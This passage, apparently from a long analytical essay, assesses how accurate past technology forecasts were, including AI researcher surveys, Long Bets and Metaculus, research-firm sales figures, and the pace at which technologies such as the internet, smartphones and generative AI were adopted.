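The difference is partly due to what people were forecasting. A single proof is enough to show that a machine can do research mathematics, and a company can release a new model to millions of people in a day. Ten million driverless cars have to be built, and each needs sensors, cleaning, charging and a city's permission to operate. Brooks argues that ideas, hype and large-scale deployment move at different speeds, and that people go wrong by assuming the speeds are the same. The forecasts for 2020 would look quite good if the question had been only whether a car could carry a passenger with nobody at the wheel.

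Mistakes also matter much more in driving. If an AI system has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, and a proof checker can discard the failures. But driverless taxis that completed 99% of their journeys safely would fail about 510 times a day at California's rate of 51,000 daily rides, and no city would accept that. Essays fall in between, since a reader can correct a poor sentence before handing the work in.

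Forecasters in 2016 also seem to have judged difficulty by what people find difficult. The researchers expected a robot to fold laundry 37 years before a machine could do research mathematics, but the mathematics came first. In January 2026 Brooks still described the grasping in humanoid robot makers' videos as "painfully slow". Most adults can fold a shirt and few can prove a new theorem, but a computer can store and check the symbols in a proof exactly, whereas a shirt is a different shape every time. The researchers may also have overestimated the difficulty of automating their own job, which they thought would take at least 80 years, about twice as long as a surgeon's.

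Brooks describes a related mistake, which is to generalize from one skill in a machine as we would in a person. When a person can discuss an X-ray image, we can safely assume a good deal about what else they can do, but the same assumption often fails for machines. A car that drove smoothly along a sunny road in 2015 looked like a competent driver, but the demonstration gave little evidence of how it would handle fog, roadworks or an unlit traffic light. Language programs were making silly mistakes at the time, so people were not tempted to overrate them.

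Google researchers also didn't publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models, until June 2017, a year after the survey. Brooks came as close as anyone to allowing for such an invention when he predicted in January 2018 that a generally recognised "next big thing" in AI would appear between 2023 and 2027, though he had no idea that it would be language models. But an unknown invention can't fully explain the forecasting errors, because the researchers in 2023 knew about transformers and their forecasts for mathematics were still off by more than twenty years.

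Frey and Brooks disagree about what delayed self-driving cars. Frey believes the technology largely works and that regulation, insurance and public trust have yet to catch up. Brooks thinks driving was much harder to automate than everyone believed. The record up to 2024 mostly supports Brooks. Regulators in Arizona and California let companies test without drivers years before there were many cars to approve, and Argo closed because Ford no longer expected the technology to be ready soon, not because a city had turned it away. Frey's explanation may fit the next few years better, now that Waymo has a service it can copy from one city to another.

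## What large samples of expert forecasts show

Researchers have scored several large collections of specialists' forecasts and found that between 14% and 76% were correct. Much of that range comes from differences in what the scorers counted as correct. At horizons of about ten years, specialists seem to have been right a little more than a third of the time, compared with 27% for the popular book *Future Stuff* and 42% for Kurzweil.

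### One in three at ten years

The study by Mullins is the closest match to the popular cases, and its 30% scoring window also suits them. Mullins's team extracted 761 checkable forecasts from 16 documents that bodies such as the United Nations and NASA published between 1964 and 2000. Open Philanthropy had picked documents that looked careful and were written for a serious audience. The team could determine the outcomes of 435 forecasts, and 152 of those (35%) came true within the window.

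Only 47 of the 435 forecasts looked ten years ahead, and 16 of those (34%) came true. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 48%. The 47 include forecasts about populations and economies as well as technology. Across all horizons, 37% of technology forecasts came true (47 of 128). Economic forecasts did worst, with 19% correct (17 of 91).

An earlier study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, including Mullins, 2013), covers technology alone and uses the same 30% window. According to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), the 2013 study found accuracy of 38–39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones.

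The two studies disagree about longer horizons, where Mullins found 33% at eleven to twenty years and 36% beyond twenty. They used the same window and much of the same method, so they probably disagree because they chose different documents. If so, a different set of documents could easily have changed the ten-year figure too.

Mullins's 30% window also makes longer-range forecasts easier to get right by chance, because it grows with the horizon. It covers seven years for a ten-year forecast but 19 for a thirty-year one, which Mullins estimates raises a random guess's chance of success from 12% to 32%. So although success rates were similar across horizons, ten-year forecasts did nearly three times as well as guessing, while those beyond twenty years did only slightly better than guessing. Mullins's comparison doesn't show this difference because it uses a single average chance level of 21%.

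### Trend lines and expert judgement

Mullins found that forecasters who extended a measured trend were right 48% of the time (38 of 80), while those who relied on expert judgement were right 16% of the time (10 of 61).

The expert figure is weak evidence about experts in general, because all ten hits, and all but one of the 61 forecasts, come from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The report predicted the bazooka, which had been invented 22 years earlier. Nearly a quarter of its forecasts were for 36 years ahead, and all of those failed. Without them, the hit rate would be a little over 20%.

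The trend figure is based on three documents. A NASA study of space technology was right on 19 of 28 forecasts (68%), a United Nations projection of city and country populations on 17 of 40 (43%), and a United Nations report on farming on 2 of 10 (20%). The gap in accuracy between the best and worst of these documents is wider than the gap between trend and expert forecasts. Each document also covered a different subject, so these data can't show how much of the difference between trend and expert forecasts is due to the method.

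Mullins concluded that every method beats an uninformed guess, but the statistical test doesn't support this. Mullins assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing, then tested whether the data disproved it. The main analysis excludes three expert forecasts as outliers, and the remaining 58 had a hit rate of 17%, against 21% for guessing. That was not low enough to disprove the assumption, so Mullins counted the experts as better than chance. In an appendix that includes all 61 forecasts, the experts have nine hits instead of ten and do significantly worse than guessing at the usual 5% level. The trend forecasts had a hit rate well above 21%.

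Fye and colleagues had found that, in their sample, expert judgement produced the most forecasts that came true at some point. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. This is plausible, since an engineer may know that a device is possible without knowing when anyone will pay for it. But in Mullins's sample, only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts had come true at any date, compared with 52 of the 78 forecasts from trends.

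### A looser rule and a score of 76%

Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much higher figure. They collected 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020, made between 1991 and the end of the 1990s, and asked ten senior Army scientists to rate them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average rating was 0.76.

Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as entirely true if, by 2020, somebody in any technologically developed country had proved a working system in tests, put it on sale or used it even experimentally. They didn't require wide adoption because they didn't want to penalise a forecaster when no war had created a need for the weapon. They also argue that readiness is easier to judge than adoption, which depends on markets and competitors.

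The rule has no lower limit on dates, so forecasts of things that already existed get credit. One source forecast a stealthy cruise missile in 1996, though American bombers had been carrying one since the early 1990s. Another forecast laser-guided tank ammunition, which Soviet tanks had in the 1980s.

Other choices probably lowered the score. Kott and Perconti turned cautious statements (for example, that a technology might be possible if research went well) into claims that it would be available. Mullins would have excluded the cautious statements. Kott and Perconti also published in 2018, so the assessors judged the forecasts at least two years before the deadline.

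Partial credit matters less, because 71 of the 81 forecasts received a final rating of 0 or 1. If only ratings above one half count as hits, 59 forecasts (73%) succeeded. Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the forecasts pointed to a promising direction of research, but a technology can stay promising for decades without working.

### Computing and everything else

Several of the studies found that forecasts about information technology did better than others. The best-known example comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight technologists and futurists rate the list. They judged about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications to be right, compared with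 no more than half in any of the other eight fields.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes how each judge rated 100 forecasts from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 did. The four best-rated forecasts included business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and cheap worldwide communication. Two of the four worst were about human hibernation, one for hours or days and one for months or years, so a single mistake counted twice.

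In the military sample, forecasts about sensing, computing and communications averaged 0.87 for accuracy, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Forecasts about weapons aimed at a visible target scored lowest, at 0.50. A gap this large between the two groups would arise by chance less than 4% of the time, even on the less favourable of Kott and Perconti's two tests. Fye and colleagues also found that computers and robots were easier to forecast than other technologies, but could not explain why from their data.

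Albright's explanation is that computing power had been rising and its price falling for years by 1967, so forecasters only had to assume that these trends would continue. Kurzweil makes a similar argument, and it fits his accurate forecast of supercomputer speeds. The wording probably helped too, because "pervasive business use of computers" is a much broader target than a missile defence that is cheap and works.

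Kahn and Wiener were far too confident in every field. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates that these innovations would arrive before 2000. They listed another 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds that Muehlhauser converts to between 17% and 83%, so the odds for the first hundred must have been above 83%. If each of those had odds of 90%, the Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45, which is worse than the 0.33 for *Future Stuff*. Karnofsky concludes more mildly that people often get 40–50% of their interesting long-range predictions right and go wrong mainly by sounding sure of them.

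The 45% figure seems fairly reliable. Andy Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, graded the same list alone and found that 49% of the forecasts had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close. Giving half credit for the near misses would raise his figure to about 61%. Hines had earlier rated his own and his colleagues' forecasts about 67% accurate, so he may be a lenient grader in general, or, like Kurzweil, he may grade his own forecasts more leniently.

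### Forecasts that never came true have no timing error

Mullins and Fye et al. both report that forecast dates are too early about as often as they are too late. This is surprising, because many of the popular forecasts were for things that came late or never. If it were true, readers would have no reason to add a few years to every predicted date.

The finding applies only to events that happened, because Mullins had to leave the others out of the timing analysis. Of the 423 forecasts in the main analysis, 236 had come true at some date and 187 had not. The 236 came true about a year earlier than forecast on average. But if half of them were late, as "equally often" implies, then about 118 forecasts came true late and 187 had not come true, together 72% of the total.

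Some of the 187 forecasts could never be given a date because they could only be right or wrong, such as a forecast that a population will grow by a certain percentage a year. The effect of leaving out unfulfilled forecasts is easier to see in the RAND forecasts, which were mostly about inventions. The 19 that came true did so 6.3 years early on average, which makes the experts look too cautious. The other 39 had been forecast for 2000 or earlier and still had not come true in 2018, so each was at least 18 years late. Including them as exactly 18 years late changes the average from six years early to ten years late.

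Open Philanthropy found further problems with how Mullins measured timing errors. Mullins assigned an error of zero to many forecasts that weren't about timing, which makes the average look better than it was. One was that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. Other forecasts received large negative errors because they described something that was already true. In 1975, NASA correctly described the antennas it would have for deep-space communication in 1985, but Mullins marked the forecast wrong by 13 years because the antennas had been in place since 1972. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

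Mullins also removed 12 forecasts with errors of more than 23 years. Nine of these were for events that happened earlier than predicted, including five that had happened before the forecast was made. Removing them was reasonable, but those five account for some of the apparent pessimism.

Mullins used the earlier study's method, so the same gap very likely affects Fye and colleagues' result. It certainly affects TechCast, an online panel of experts that forecasts when technologies will arrive. KMWorld's *The Future of the Future* reports that several technologies arrived within about three years of the forecast date, but it leaves out any that were due and didn't arrive. It also reports that the panel's forecasts varied by about three years over the project's first 15 years, which measures the experts' consistency rather than their accuracy.

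Albright, and Kott and Perconti, avoided the problem by asking only whether the predicted invention existed by the deadline, so one that never arrived counts as a failure like any other.

### Popular writers and experts compared

The table compares the expert samples with some of the popular ones. The first six rows are the fairest comparison because their forecasts all look ahead about ten years or a little less.

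| Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology forecasts scored by Fye and colleagues | 6–10 years | Happened within the 30% window | 38–39% |
| Ten-year forecasts scored by Mullins | 10 years | Happened within the 30% window | 34% |
| World Economic Forum executives | 10 years | Threshold reached by 2025 | 13% |
| Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 | 10 years | Volunteers rated it at least weakly true | 42% and 30% |
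| *Future Stuff* | 5–11 years | On sale within the 30% window | 27% |
| Thomas Frey's list | 10 years | Common by 2026 | 14% |
| Kahn and Wiener's innovations | 33 years | Judges' average of 2 or better | 45% |
| Military forecasts scored by Kott and Perconti | 20–30 years | Tested, on sale or in use | 76% |
| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | 30 years or more | Right, leaving out near misses | 44% |

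By these figures, popular writers did at most slightly worse than experts. *Future Stuff* scored seven percentage points lower than Mullins's ten-year forecasts, a difference that would often arise by chance with samples of 45 and 47. One of Kurzweil's two scores is higher than the expert scores and the other is lower.

Accuracy seems to have depended more on what the forecasters were asked to predict than on who they were. The two lowest rates came from an expert survey and a popular list, both consisting largely of predictions that many people would be using a technology. The highest came from a study that counted a prediction as correct if there was even one working example. *Future Stuff* would score much higher under that rule, since Richardson found that nearly all its technologies existed in some form.

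The expert samples also contain some popular writing. Kott and Perconti drew on a US News & World Report article and a 1991 adventure novel by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer. These two sources supplied about a third of the forecasts, if a forecast made by several sources is counted once for each. Kott and Perconti declined to compare their sources because a novelist is trying to entertain, but they called some of the novel's technologies uncannily accurate.

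Arb Research's scores for the three science fiction writers can be roughly compared with those for Kahn and Wiener, two of the most respected professionals in the field. The comparison is rough because the novelists' predictions had much longer horizons, most of them assumed because the predictions had no dates. The novelists got 171 predictions right and 218 wrong, or 44%, against 45% for Kahn and Wiener. Counting near misses as failures lowers the novelists' rate to 37%. On the small set of difficult, dated predictions about pure technology, the novelists got 11 of 18 right.

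Comparisons like these are crude because each group chose its own questions. The specialists wrote about city populations and space antennas, while Abrams and Bernstein wrote about stress gum and round refrigerators. Mullins also could not verify more than 40% of the forecasts that seemed checkable, and nobody knows whether those were more or less accurate than the rest. A proper test would ask experts and popular writers the same questions and score their answers by the same rule.

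The closest evidence is an old study, Wise (1976), *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, which compared predictions by American experts and non-experts with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and this count is generous because it includes predictions not yet fulfilled. General technical expertise made little or no difference to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject made none. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which matches Asimov's record.

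Wise also found that people who expected things to stay the same were right about as often as those who expected change, but on Sam Lessin's list for 2020, predictions of continuity were right much more often. Wise's predictions came from many people over fifty years, so Lessin's result may be due in large part to one decade when the largest technology companies kept their positions.

Newer evidence comes from world politics, where Philip Tetlock asked specialists and generalists the same questions in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored their forecasts for five, ten and 25 years ahead. The specialists were better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change.

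## Bets, prediction markets and market forecasts over the same years

A "market forecast" can be a price in a betting market, a research firm's sales forecast, or the growth investors must expect to justify a share price. Bettors lose money if they are wrong, whereas a research firm's clients pay before anyone knows the outcome. Shareholders are betting on a company rather than a technology.

### How a bet or a price gives a probability

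In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, 100 points if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. At a price of 67, someone who thinks the chance is 80% expects to gain 13 points by buying, and someone who thinks it is 50% expects to gain 17 by selling. Trading moves the price until buying and selling balance, and people read a price of 67 as a probability of 67%.

Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, enter probabilities or dates rather than trade. According to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, the site publishes a median that takes account of when people made their forecasts.

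We learn less from a bet between two people. Someone who risks $1 to win $3 must think the chance of winning is at least 25%. If the odds are even, we learn only that one person thinks the event is more likely than not and the other disagrees.

### Settled bets on Long Bets

Long Bets is a website where people have made public bets about the future since 2002. According to the Long Now Foundation's *12 Long Bets and Predictions about 02020* (2020), a predictor gives an argument and an end date, and the prediction becomes a bet if a challenger accepts it. The odds are always even, and the winner's charity gets the money. In February 2017, *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* counted only 29 bets, of which nine had finished.

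Three of the settled bets were about technology. (Another bet, between Martin Rees and Steven Pinker, concerns bioterrorism.)

| Predictor and challenger | Years | Prediction | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim Griffin, Gordon Bell | 2002–2010 | A profitable video-on-demand service will have 10,000 titles and 5 million subscribers | Adoption | Right |
| Dave Winer, Martin Nisenholtz | 2002–2007 | Blogs will rank above The New York Times in Google searches for the year's top five stories | Effect | Right |
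| Jeremy Keith, Matthew Haughey | 2011–2022 | The web address of this prediction will stop working | Existence | Wrong |

Bell, who lost the first bet, was a distinguished computer engineer. The Mary Sue's *Netflix Wins a Bet from 8 Years Ago* quotes his 2002 view that "Progress has been nil", although the technology for video on demand already existed. Griffey (2010), in *Long Bet*, adds that Bell doubted five million people would want to watch films on a computer. Netflix expected to have more than 19 million subscribers by the end of 2010. Griffin won the bet, although Netflix's 100,000 titles were the ones it sent by post, so that figure doesn't show how many it streamed.

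Winer, a blogger, won a $2,000 bet for charity against Nisenholtz, who worked at The New York Times, but the terms were so loose that the judges had to write most of them. The bettors had not defined a blog, chosen a list of top stories or specified the Google search terms. The Long Now Foundation's *Decision Blogs vs New York Times* explains that the judges used the Associated Press's list and found that a blog ranked above the newspaper on four of the five stories. On oil prices, the best blog ranked 38th and the newspaper 172nd.

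Winer had argued that amateurs would beat professionals, and the evidence for this is mixed. The best user-written page ranked above the best commercial news page on three stories, mostly thanks to Wikipedia, which neither bettor had considered. But the commercial pages ranked higher on average, at 1.8 against 8.8 for the user-written pages. Rose (2007), in *Blogs vs. New York Times*, quotes a separate count by the blogger Rogers Cadenhead. He gave Winer the bet by 3–2 but found a major American news outlet above the leading blog on all five stories, so Winer won largely because one newspaper did badly in Google.

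The third bet was also narrower than the question behind it. Keith, a web developer, worried that web links soon stop working. The Long Now Foundation's *A Long Bet on Link Rot Is Resolved* cites a 2021 study in which a quarter of the links to specific pages in New York Times articles from 1998 to 2019 no longer worked. But the bet was about one page on a site whose owners care about preservation. Haughey, who won, thought the bet had "kind of" missed the mark.

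Even bets can't be used to measure accuracy the way stated odds can. If both sides imply a 50% chance, the Brier score is 0.25 whoever wins.

### Predictions that nobody bet against

Most predictions on the site never had a challenger. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* found that fewer than a quarter of those that had expired came true, though each predictor had presumably thought the event more likely than not. The rate is close to the 27% for *Future Stuff*, but the site's predictions also cover politics and physics.

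The Long Now Foundation reviewed six unchallenged technology predictions for 2020. The two correct ones were about renewable energy. In 2004 Jigar Shah predicted that renewables would supply 75% of new American electricity generation, and official forecasters expected wind and solar to make up 76% of new capacity in 2020. In 2013 Ramez Naam predicted that new solar or wind power would be cheaper than new coal or gas across at least a quarter of the continental United States. The predictions of teleported household goods, a Moon lander that needed no propellant and over-the-counter tickets to the Moon were wrong.

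The sixth is the only one with a horizon of about ten years. Danny Hillis, a co-founder of the foundation, predicted that by the end of 2020 a fusion experiment would produce more harnessable energy than it took to ignite the reaction. In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules from a fuel pellet after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light. This was two years late but within the usual window, so the prediction is a hit if only the laser light counts as input. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, and nobody harnessed the output.

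*Long Bets in 02010* (Rose, 2009) lists several predictions for 2010 without judging them. One, that people would read more than half of the world's books on digital devices, was wrong. Another, that fewer than 5% of American households would use dial-up internet, was right, since the share had fallen to about 3%.

### The Foresight Exchange and Metaculus

The Foresight Exchange was a play-money market on questions about science and society. NEC Research Institute's announcement *The power of play* (2001) reports a study in which the market's prices matched how often events happened. For example, about one in five of the contracts priced around 0.2 paid out. The announcement gives no separate result for prices set many years ahead, but it gives three prices from February 2001.

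| Event | Price | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists find the Higgs boson by 2005 | 77% | Found in 2012 | 0.593 |
| HIV is curable by 2005 | 14% | No | 0.020 |
| A Moon base exists by 2025 | 50% | No | 0.250 |

The average Brier score is 0.29, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three examples are too few to prove much, and only the Moon base had a horizon longer than five years. The Higgs price may have been due to chance timing, because physicists at CERN had seen hints of the particle a few months earlier, shortly before shutting down their collider.

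Metaculus opened in 2015, so few of its long-range questions have resolved. When the site had resolved about 1,700 yes-or-no questions, its users' combined forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.145 one year before the outcome (334 questions) and 0.133 three years before (57 questions). Five years before, the score was 0.278, but only eight questions had been open that long.

Driverless vehicles are the best-documented technology example. *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* (zavaindar, 2015), a question posted in December 2015, drew 198 forecasters, who put the chance at 35%. The answer was no, which gives the forecast a squared error of 0.12. The horizon was only two years, and 35% was a high estimate for a product nobody was close to selling.

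Metaculus' *When will the first driverless cargo truck make a cross-USA trip?* (2017) was a harder test. The 232 forecasters had a median date of June 2020 and gave the trip a 75% chance of happening by November 2021. It had not happened by January 2025, the last date the question allowed, so the median was at least four and a half years too early. The group scored −49, which is worse than the zero a forecaster would have scored by spreading the odds evenly over all the permitted dates.

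Anthony (2017) asked when half of new American cars would be fully autonomous (*In what year will half of new cars sold in the US*). This is a question about adoption. Users estimate that this will happen in December 2031, so nobody can score the forecast yet.

Early results on artificial intelligence seem to point the other way. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 41 questions that asked for a date. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecast. But when most questions are about the distant future, the first to resolve will mostly be those that resolve earlier than forecast. Mullins's timing errors had the same problem, because they left out inventions that never arrived. A fairer check is to compare how many questions had resolved with how many should have by then. Users had given four questions a 25–50% chance of resolving by that point, and one did,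 about what the odds implied.

### Money tied up for ten years

*Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* assumes that the stakes in a bet earn 3% a year, while shares would earn 7%. At those rates, someone who bets at even odds for ten years with probability p of winning expects 2p × 1.03¹⁰ for each dollar staked, compared with 1.07¹⁰ from shares. The bet is worthwhile only if p is more than (1.07/1.03)¹⁰ ÷ 2, or 73%. For a two-year bet the figure is 54%, and beyond about 18 years even someone certain to win would earn more from shares.

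The opponent also needs to be 73% sure, so a ten-year bet makes financial sense only if one person puts the chance above 73% and the other puts it below 27%. People with moderate opinions, who may well be the best informed, don't bet.

Prediction markets have a similar problem with unlikely events. If a ten-year contract is priced at 10 points, a trader who is sure the event won't happen can put up 90 points and collect 100 at the end. That return of about 1% a year gives the trader little reason to correct the price. Tying up play money matters less, but a Foresight Exchange player still couldn't use points committed until 2025 on next year's questions. This may help explain why a Moon base was priced at 50%.

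If few people trade, the latest price may be months old or reflect one person's opinion. According to the same essay, Long Bets had almost no activity for a decade, probably because it allowed only even odds, gave bettors a poor return on their stakes, and did little to maintain or publicize the site.

The interest lost on stakes is easier to fix than the lack of traders. The investor Warren Buffett won a ten-year bet that an index fund would beat hedge funds. The stakes went into a US Treasury bond and later into shares of his own company, instead of staying with the site.

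It is less clear whether bettors need real money. *Statistical tests of real-money versus play-money prediction markets* (Rosenbloom and Notz, 2006) found real-money markets significantly more accurate on subjects other than sport. Hypermind (2026), which runs a play-money market, analysed 1,141 of its questions and reported a Brier score of 0.119. After adjusting for subject, it put two real-money rivals, Polymarket and Kalshi, at 0.155 and 0.151, and concluded that all three were about equally accurate. Hypermind has an obvious interest in this result, and most of its questions were about politics and economics. Neither study tested ten-year technology forecasts.

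### Sales forecasts from research firms

Research firms seldom publish figures for more than about five years ahead, so most of the examples here are easier tests than a ten-year forecast.

In early 2015 Gartner expected companies to sell about 70 million smart watches and wristbands that year and 514 million a year within five years, which required growth of 49% a year. IDC, a rival firm, counted sales of about 160 million smart watches and wristbands in 2019 and under 200 million in 2020, roughly a third of the forecast. IDC's total for all wearable devices in 2020 was about 445 million, which would make Gartner's forecast look only 16% too high, but well over half of those devices were wireless earphones.

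In 2011, IDC forecast that companies would ship 982 million smartphones in 2015, about a fifth of them running Microsoft's Windows. It later counted 1.43 billion, of which about 2% ran Windows, so its forecast was too low for smartphones overall and nearly seven times too high for Windows phones. Nokia, then the largest phone maker, had just adopted Windows, and IDC seems to have assumed that Nokia's customers would stay. MIT Technology Review's 2010 list also combined sound general ideas with poor choices of product.

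In January 2014, IHS Automotive forecast worldwide sales of about 230,000 self-driving cars in 2025, including cars that still had controls for a driver. Actual sales were probably below 20,000, less than a tenth of the forecast, even counting the few models that let drivers look away from the road in slow traffic.

### What Cisco's share price required

A share price implies a forecast of profits, but working out that forecast takes some assumptions. Cisco, which makes equipment that directs internet traffic, is a good example because it was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Its shares then cost about $80, and it earned $0.36 a share in the financial year that ended that July.

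If investors wanted a return of 10% a year, all of it had to come from the share price, because Cisco paid no dividend at the time. The price would have to rise from $80 to about $207 (80 × 1.1¹⁰) by 2010. If Cisco was by then a mature company whose shares cost 20 times its yearly earnings, it would need to earn $207 ÷ 20, or about $10.40 a share. That is 29 times its earnings in 2000, so earnings would have to grow 40% a year for ten years.

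Cisco actually earned $1.33 a share in 2010, after growth of 14% a year. The decade was good for the business, but the shares had fallen to about $26 and did not close above their 2000 peak until December 2025.

Other assumptions would change the required growth but not the conclusion. If investors had accepted a return of 5% a year and the shares still cost 40 times earnings in 2010, earnings would have needed to grow by about 25% a year.

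Shares in a company with a one in ten chance of becoming enormous can be fairly priced and still usually disappoint, because the price is an average of many possible futures. This explains disappointing returns less well for a whole industry, where the winners should make up for the losers. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, was worth less than half as much in March 2010 as at its peak ten years earlier.

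The investors were right to be optimistic about the internet, as the number of people online grew about fivefold over the decade, to around two billion. But they wrongly assumed that Cisco's profits would grow even faster than the internet.

### Forecasts of the same technology

Electronic books are one of the few subjects that attracted popular, expert and market forecasts at about the same time. In 2000, when The New York Times Magazine was promising electronic paper, Andersen Consulting told American publishers that electronic books would make up about 10% of consumer book sales by 2005. The share was well under 1% in 2005 and passed 10% in about 2011.

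| Subject | Popular writers | Experts | Bettors and online forecasters | Research firms and consultants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicles, 2014–17 | The Guardian: readers are permanent backseat drivers from 2020. Wrong | Technology executives: 10% of American cars by 2025. Wrong | Metaculus: a truck crosses the country by mid-2020. Wrong | IHS: 230,000 sales in 2025. Wrong |
| Electronic books, from 2000 | New York Times Magazine: electronic paper replaces ordinary paper by 2010. Wrong | – | Long Bets user: over half of books read digitally by 2010. Wrong | Andersen: 10% of sales by 2005. Right but about six years late |
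| Wearable devices, 2015 | – | Technology executives: 10% of people in connected clothes by 2025. Wrong | – | Gartner: 514 million watches and bands a year by 2020. Wrong |

These forecasts are far too few to rank popular writers, experts and markets by accuracy. Only driverless vehicles have an entry in every column, and no two of those forecasts made the same claim. The sources were also not independent, because journalists read research firms' figures and executives read both the journalism and the figures.

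All of the forecasts in the table expected too much too soon. A Long Bets user made a less typical prediction, that nobody would market a fully autonomous car to the general public by 2025. In 2017 *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* gave this only a 20% chance. The prediction came true if it refers to cars that people can buy, though by then Waymo was selling driverless rides to the public.

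The executives' forecast was further off than IHS's, however. Even if all 230,000 cars in the IHS forecast had gone to American buyers, they would have made up less than 0.1% of the cars on the country's roads, compared with the executives' 10%. IHS was forecasting yearly sales, which have to start near zero, while the executives were judging a share of all the cars in the country.

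## How fast and how widely technologies spread, against the forecasts

The forecasters were better at predicting that a product would exist than that many people would use it, although the gap is less certain than it looks. The table shows how many of the forecasts with a verdict came true.

| Forecasts | Existence | Adoption | Effect | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Future Stuff*, 1989 | 12 of 43 | 0 of 2 | – | 27% |
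| New York Times Magazine for 2010 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 2 | – | 0% |
| Sam Lessin for 2020 | – | 10 of 15 | 2 of 4 | 63% |
| News articles for 2020 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 | – | 14% |
| Elon and Pew scenarios for 2020 | – | 0 of 2 | 1 of 5 | 14% |
| World Economic Forum executives for 2025 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 11 | – | 13% |
| Thomas Frey for 2026 | – | 5 of 36 | – | 14% |
| AI researchers, four milestones due by 2026 | 3 of 4 | – | – | 75% |
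| Settled technology bets on Long Bets | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 67% |
| **Total** | **18 of 62 (29%)** | **16 of 73 (22%)** | **4 of 10 (40%)** | **26%** |
| Kurzweil for 2009 | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated | 42% or 30% |
| MIT Technology Review, 2010 | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated | 50% for ideas, 10% for products |
| Specialists' ten-year forecasts (Mullins) | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated | 34% |

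The totals of 29% and 22% are close, but nine of the 16 adoption claims that came true were Lessin's forecasts that a leading company would stay on top or that a trend would continue. Without those nine, seven of 64 adoption claims (11%) came true.

Comparing claims within the same source is fairer, because the sources differ in subject and scoring. Five sources contain both existence and adoption claims. In those five, 15 of 58 existence claims came true (26%), compared with one of 20 adoption claims (5%). If the hits in each source had fallen at random among its existence and adoption claims, adoption claims would have done this badly about 9% of the time. The difference is probably real, but these samples are not enough to prove it. The ten effect claims are too few to compare, and half of them are loosely worded scenarios from Elon and Pew.

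### How long adoption takes

Most of the adoption claims would have required a technology to spread faster than almost any earlier technology had. The next table shows roughly how many years each technology took, from first sale, to reach 10%, 50% and 90% of American homes or adults.

| Technology | First sale | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone (homes) | 1877 | 25 | 69 | 93 |
| Television (homes) | 1939 | 11 | 15 | 23 |
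| Personal computer (homes) | 1977 | 9 | 23 | Not reached, unless phones and tablets count |
| Internet (adults) | 1989 | 6 | 11 | 30 |
| Smartphone (adults) | 1994 | 14 | 19 | 29 |
| Generative AI (adults under 65 who use it) | 2022 | Under 1 | 3 | Not yet |

Of television, the internet, the smartphone and generative AI, only generative AI reached half of its potential users within ten years. Anyone who forecasts that a product not yet on sale will be in most homes in a decade is therefore predicting that it will spread faster than the other three did.

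How fast a technology appears to spread depends heavily on the starting date. The smartphone took about one, six and 16 years to reach the three levels if it began with Apple's iPhone in 2007, but IBM sold a phone with a touchscreen and email in 1994. Similarly, OpenAI was selling access to a language model in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Using a free chatbot also takes much less commitment than buying a television.

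Economists often describe adoption with an S-shaped curve. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) gives the usual formula for the share of adopters at time t: c ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bt)). The share levels off at c, b is the speed, and a sets the starting point. The curve is symmetrical, so if everyone eventually adopts a technology, it should take as long to go from 50% to 90% as from 10% to 50%.

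In practice, going from 50% to 90% adoption took longer than going from 10% to 50%. Internet use among American adults rose from 10% to 50% in about five years, but took another 19 to reach 90%. Smartphones took five years and then ten, and television took four and then eight. A forecaster who extends the steep middle of the curve will predict that the last third of the population adopts a technology much sooner than it does.

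### Arrival and breadth across countries

Technologies take longer still to reach the rest of the world. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention. Fink and colleagues extended this work to 31 technologies and found an average of 41 years. The lag was 117 years for spinning spindles, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks.

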